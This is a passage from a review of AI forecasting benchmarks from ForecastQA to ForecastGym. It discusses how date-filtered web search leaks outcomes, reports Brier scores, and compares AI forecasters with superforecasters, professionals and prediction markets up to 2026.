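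El Lahib and colleagues also measured how such pages affect a forecaster's score. They used 93 yes-no questions from 2025 for which at least one page revealed the answer. On the one-outcome form of the Brier score, where always saying 50% gets 0.25, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages graded 3 or 4. The clean pages made almost no difference, although there were more than 70 per question. This resembles the small gain from articles in ForecastQA, though gpt-oss-120b is a far more capable model. The 93 questions were not a random sample, so the result may not hold more widely.

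None of this measures how much leaks helped the ForecastQA students. The audit used Metaculus questions, and most of the differences between its conditions and the students' made leaks more likely. Searches on older questions leak more because pages have had longer to change. Some later information, relevant or not, appeared on 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 but on 27% for those from 2025. The students searched within about two years of most of the events, so the rates for recent questions are the better guide. They would also have opened only a handful of pages per question, while the audit collected a hundred.

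The chance that a search leaks later information depends heavily on how many pages it returns. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system that searches the web, estimated that only about 1.65% of the system's search results leaked later information. The developers removed the forecasts that an automated check had flagged, including many harmless ones, and concluded that leakage had no material effect on performance. Their estimate and the audit's figure measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. If each page had an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, a search that returned 100 pages would include at least one leak 81% of the time, compared with 15% for a search that returned ten.

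A similar calculation estimates how much leaks could have raised the students' score. If a leaked page always led to the right answer, and the students would otherwise have got 71.2% of those questions right, leaks on about 28% of the questions would explain the whole rise to 79.4%. Students opening ten pages or fewer would probably have found leaks on fewer questions than that, unless the leaking pages tended to rank near the top. Leakage could therefore account for part of the gain from Google, and better searching probably accounts for much of the rest.

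There is some reason to think revealing pages do rank higher. Paleka and colleagues point out that a search engine uses later information to rank old pages. When they searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's Institute of Virology were prominent, though few people outside the field had heard of it then. The ranking can give a forecaster a hint even if every page really dates from before the cutoff. The students' other condition avoided both problems, because its articles came from a fixed collection and BM25 ranked them by matching words.

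## What later forecasting benchmarks kept and changed, 2022–2026

The best-known forecasting benchmarks since ForecastQA have used their own questions. Zou and colleagues cite ForecastQA mainly to criticise it. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) list it as a predecessor in *FORECASTGYM* and credit it for one feature of their design, a fixed body of evidence that other researchers can reuse. Other similarities, such as searching a dated news collection, may not come from ForecastQA, because anyone testing a forecaster on past events needs something similar.

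ForecastQA no longer tests forecasting in a current model, because the model's training data probably covers the events of 2019. Telling the model to pretend that the date is 1 August 2019 doesn't remove that knowledge, so a high score would reflect an unknown mix of memory and judgement. The dataset is still a fair test for models whose training text ends before 2019, but those are now far behind the state of the art.

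### Questions from forecasting tournaments

Autocast, Zou and colleagues' 2022 dataset, replaced the crowdworkers with experienced forecasters. Its 6,707 questions come from the forecasting platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell, where participants update their forecasts until the question closes. This also solved the problem with ForecastQA's human baseline, because the participants made their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

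Zou and colleagues handled evidence much as ForecastQA had. They collected more than 200 gigabytes of news from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by date. BM25 retrieved articles, a second model re-ranked them, and the most accurate system read the top ten. That system used T5, a larger Google model, instead of BERT.

On true-false questions, the largest T5 model got 60.0% right without articles and 65.4% with them, while the crowd got 92.4%. On multiple-choice questions, articles raised the model's score from 26.8% to 35.8%, compared with 81.0% for the crowd. Both gains are larger than the 2.5 points that articles added in ForecastQA.

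Most yes-no questions in tournaments resolve to "no", so a model can score well by always answering no. Zou and colleagues prevented this by rewriting some questions as their opposites until the two answers were equally common, which makes the 65.4% a little better than it looks.

The crowd's 92.4% comes from its last combined forecast before each question closed, when the outcome was often nearly settled. The model could retrieve articles up to the same point, so the crowd had no timing advantage. But the 27-point gap partly reflects how well people followed the latest news, and it doesn't show how either would have done several months earlier.

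Autocast's test questions resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022, and Zou and colleagues warned that a model trained on later text would not be forecasting the answers. Autocast therefore had the same weakness as ForecastQA, though it could test models trained on text about two years more recent.

Danny Halawi and three co-authors came much closer to the crowd in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). They used tournament questions that had opened after their models' training data ended. A language model wrote search queries for each question, and news services returned articles published before the forecast date. The model rated the articles for relevance and summarised the highest-rated ones. It then wrote arguments for and against the event and gave a probability. The system repeated this last step with different instructions and with a version of the model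 trained on reasoning that had previously beaten the crowd. It then averaged the forecasts, giving less weight to extreme ones.

Each step addresses a weakness in the ForecastQA experiments. Those experiments used BM25 to search once with the words of the question, whereas this system could search for things the question didn't mention. Written reasoning let it weigh articles against each other explicitly, which BERT could not do. Averaging helps with overconfidence and had already helped SAGE's human forecasters.

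The system's Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on this one-outcome version of the measure, so the system closed about 70% of the gap between that baseline and the crowd. The evaluation still relied on searching for old news after the fact, and its questions would stop being a valid test as soon as someone trained a newer model.

### Questions without answers yet

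ForecastBench asks only about events that have not happened, so a model can't have read the answer in training or find it by searching. The drawback is that a system has to wait 50 days after submitting its forecasts to appear on the main leaderboard.

It also needs a constant supply of new questions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes two sources. Software generates some questions by filling in templates with regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic indicators, counts of armed conflicts and Wikipedia entries. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability.

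The template questions take almost no effort to produce, and their answers are easy to check. But many can be answered well by looking up a time series and extrapolating it, which SAGE's statistical software could already do in 2019. The institute considers the market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill, because they often concern one-off events.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch returned to the news for their questions. They argue that questions from recurring data are too similar to one another or too trivial. Their system starts with a piece of text, usually a recent news article, as ForecastQA's crowdworkers did. But it uses the article only as a source of ideas and asks about something that may happen later. Because the answer isn't known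 when the question is written, the wording can't give it away.

A language model with web access reads the text and proposes up to seven rough questions. A second model adds exact rules for deciding each answer. Three separate checkers, also language models, then judge whether each question is worth forecasting, whether its wording is clear, and whether software will be able to determine the answer later. A question passes only if all three give it the top rating.

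In autumn 2025, the system turned 2,500 texts into 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 of them, or about 11%. ForecastQA's human checkers had kept 69%. The two rates come from different tasks, but the newer filter is evidently much stricter. It can be stricter because little work is lost when a question is rejected.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions can be settled without ambiguity. An expert checked 100 of them and found three that had to be cancelled. A US government shutdown, not a fault in the system, caused one of the cancellations by stopping publication of the data. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 92% to 99%.

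The figure also covers only whether a question could be settled. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and called another 25 trivial or uninteresting, which left about three quarters that they considered good. Bosse and colleagues note that Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions. But the questions Bosse and colleagues used were all due to end within about three months, while Metaculus also runs questions lasting years, which leaves more time for problems to arise.

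Language models also determined the answers: three copies of Gemini 3 Pro looked up what had happened, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. The expert disagreed with the result on four of the 100 questions, including two of the three that should have been cancelled. An error rate of about 5% hardly matters when ranking models with very different scores, but it could obscure small differences between good models.

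The answer to about 29% of the questions was "yes". Someone who knew this in advance and always forecast 29% would have a Brier score of 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149, so both could clearly tell likely events from unlikely ones. Bosse and colleagues did not ask people to forecast the same questions, so the scores only show how the models compare with one another.

### Recording the evidence before the outcome

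Scores on a live benchmark are harder to interpret and reproduce than scores on ForecastQA. Each system does its own searching, so a good score could come from finding better articles or from reading them better. Researchers can't repeat the test under the same conditions a year later, because the web will have changed.

ForecastGym, published in November 2026, again gives models a fixed set of evidence. Tao and colleagues chose 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within 14 days. To keep the outcomes uncertain, they left out events that the market gave a chance below 10% or above 90%. Starting on 14 September, their software queried four commercial search services every two days and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, they showed models the stored results in date order and asked for a forecast at each date.

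ForecastQA used a collection of dated articles, while ForecastGym uses a record of what a search service returned on each date. Everything in the record was public at the time, even if a page carries the wrong date or its owner later rewrites it, and the search ranking can't reflect later events. The questions will still stop being valid tests for models trained on text from after September 2026, so Tao and colleagues recommend testing each model only on batches of questions that opened after its release.

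To test whether the recording was necessary, Tao and colleagues repeated some of the searches with each service's date filter after 60 of the questions had been settled. A language model with access to the outcomes checked whether the results nearly stated the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the same results.

| Search results | Questions with the answer all but revealed | Gemini's Brier score |
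|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded while questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

The 92% is the worst case, from one service on 60 questions. Exa's filter removes pages with late dates but keeps pages with no date, and most of the pages it kept were undated. The 10% for the live recording is mostly false alarms and results that were already public, which gives an idea of how reliable the judge is. The difference is still very large. A mediocre forecaster became an excellent one because its evidence contained the answers, often as final scores of games or company earnings reports.

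This supports the audit by El Lahib and colleagues and makes scores from date-filtered web searches hard to trust unless someone has checked the pages.

### Why the models trailed the market

Every model Tao and colleagues tested did worse than the market when given the recorded evidence. At the last date before each event, the market's Brier score was 0.176. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 0.217 and 0.220, too close to rank. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.244, largely because it gave some events probabilities too close to zero. GPT-6.1 Sol, released after the outcomes were known, scored 0.208.

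Without articles, all five scored between 0.258 and 0.300, worse than a constant forecast of 50%. In ForecastQA, by contrast, closed-book BERT had done far better than guessing. The difference is probably because ForecastGym's questions contain few clues to their answers. Traders did not write any of them from an article about the outcome, and the filter on market prices removed those that could be answered from general knowledge.

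Gemini's score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255 depending on the search service, a wider spread than the one between the four main models. When Gemini used BM25 to search everything recorded so far, it scored 0.249, against 0.218 when it kept its own notes. ForecastQA retrieved articles only with BM25, so this result is further reason to think that weak retrieval held BERT back.

Tao and colleagues looked more closely at the cases where the models trailed the market most. In a language model's assessment, public information that the searches missed accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as evidence that the models misread. For one album, every service returned forecasts of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while market prices implied near certainty that sales would exceed 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Traders were evidently watching sales or streaming data that the searches did not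 reach.

Some errors were plain misreadings. One question needed more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week, and every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three still gave probabilities of 43% to 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

The breakdown deserves some caution because the model that produced it knew the outcomes, which makes it easy to pick out the one fact that pointed to each one. The ForecastQA students had the same hindsight problem. The finding about search services does not depend on the model's judgement, and it supports the same conclusion.

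A model that forecasts less accurately than the market can still be useful if its forecasts contain information that the market price doesn't reflect. Mixing a little of its forecast into the price would then make the price more accurate. Tao and colleagues tried this, and even a blend that gave most of the weight to the market did worse than the market alone. Simple bets against the market also lost money. On this evidence, the models had little information that the price didn't already reflect.

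The market is harder to beat than any earlier human baseline. Its traders can use any source and have money at stake, and some of them may be programs. The models had only what one search service returned. Tao and colleagues also used a simple forecasting agent and relied heavily on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they chose for its speed and low cost. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well the specialised systems that now lead the public leaderboards would perform.

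### How AI forecasters compare with people in 2026

Those systems have caught up with expert forecasters on some tests. On ForecastBench, the best models first passed the typical member of the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several had probably matched the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models, much like the system from Halawi and colleagues.

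"Parity" here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference. The data for Cassi are quite compatible with equal skill. A real gap that the test was too weak to detect is more plausible for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, whose p-values were about 0.15.

The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions from the ones current systems answer. The institute therefore has to estimate statistically how the two would compare today, and it acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

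The evidence is strongest for questions built from data series, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. But entrants can see the market price, and a system that copies a good price will score well. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI tied to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts to news.

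Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. Its objection is still sensible, and ForecastGym gives it some support, since models without access to the market price did clearly worse than the market. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's professional forecasters as beating the models "by a large margin", but this argument is weaker because that was true only until the middle of 2025.

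Metaculus provides the cleanest of these comparisons because people and bots answer the same new questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026.

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could be ahead by several points, but the gap is clearly no longer 20 points.

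Human professionals still took the top four places on a leaderboard of individual forecasters, and they held six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points worse than the professionals, so adding weaker bots hurt the team's score more than the extra averaging helped it.

AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. One won the summer 2026 cup, and *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that it was the first AI to win. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville took this back in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). By then de Neufville was working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that had come third in the spring cup.

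The cup's results are compatible with Wilson's. Points in the cup add up over many questions and reward frequent updating, which favors programs because fatigue and other commitments limit how often people can update. Wilson compares people and bots on the same questions, so stamina matters less.

Nearly all of these tests ask whether a particular event will happen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls these traditional questions. He thinks AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on them, and that the next test is conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions are harder to score because only one of the possible election results happens.
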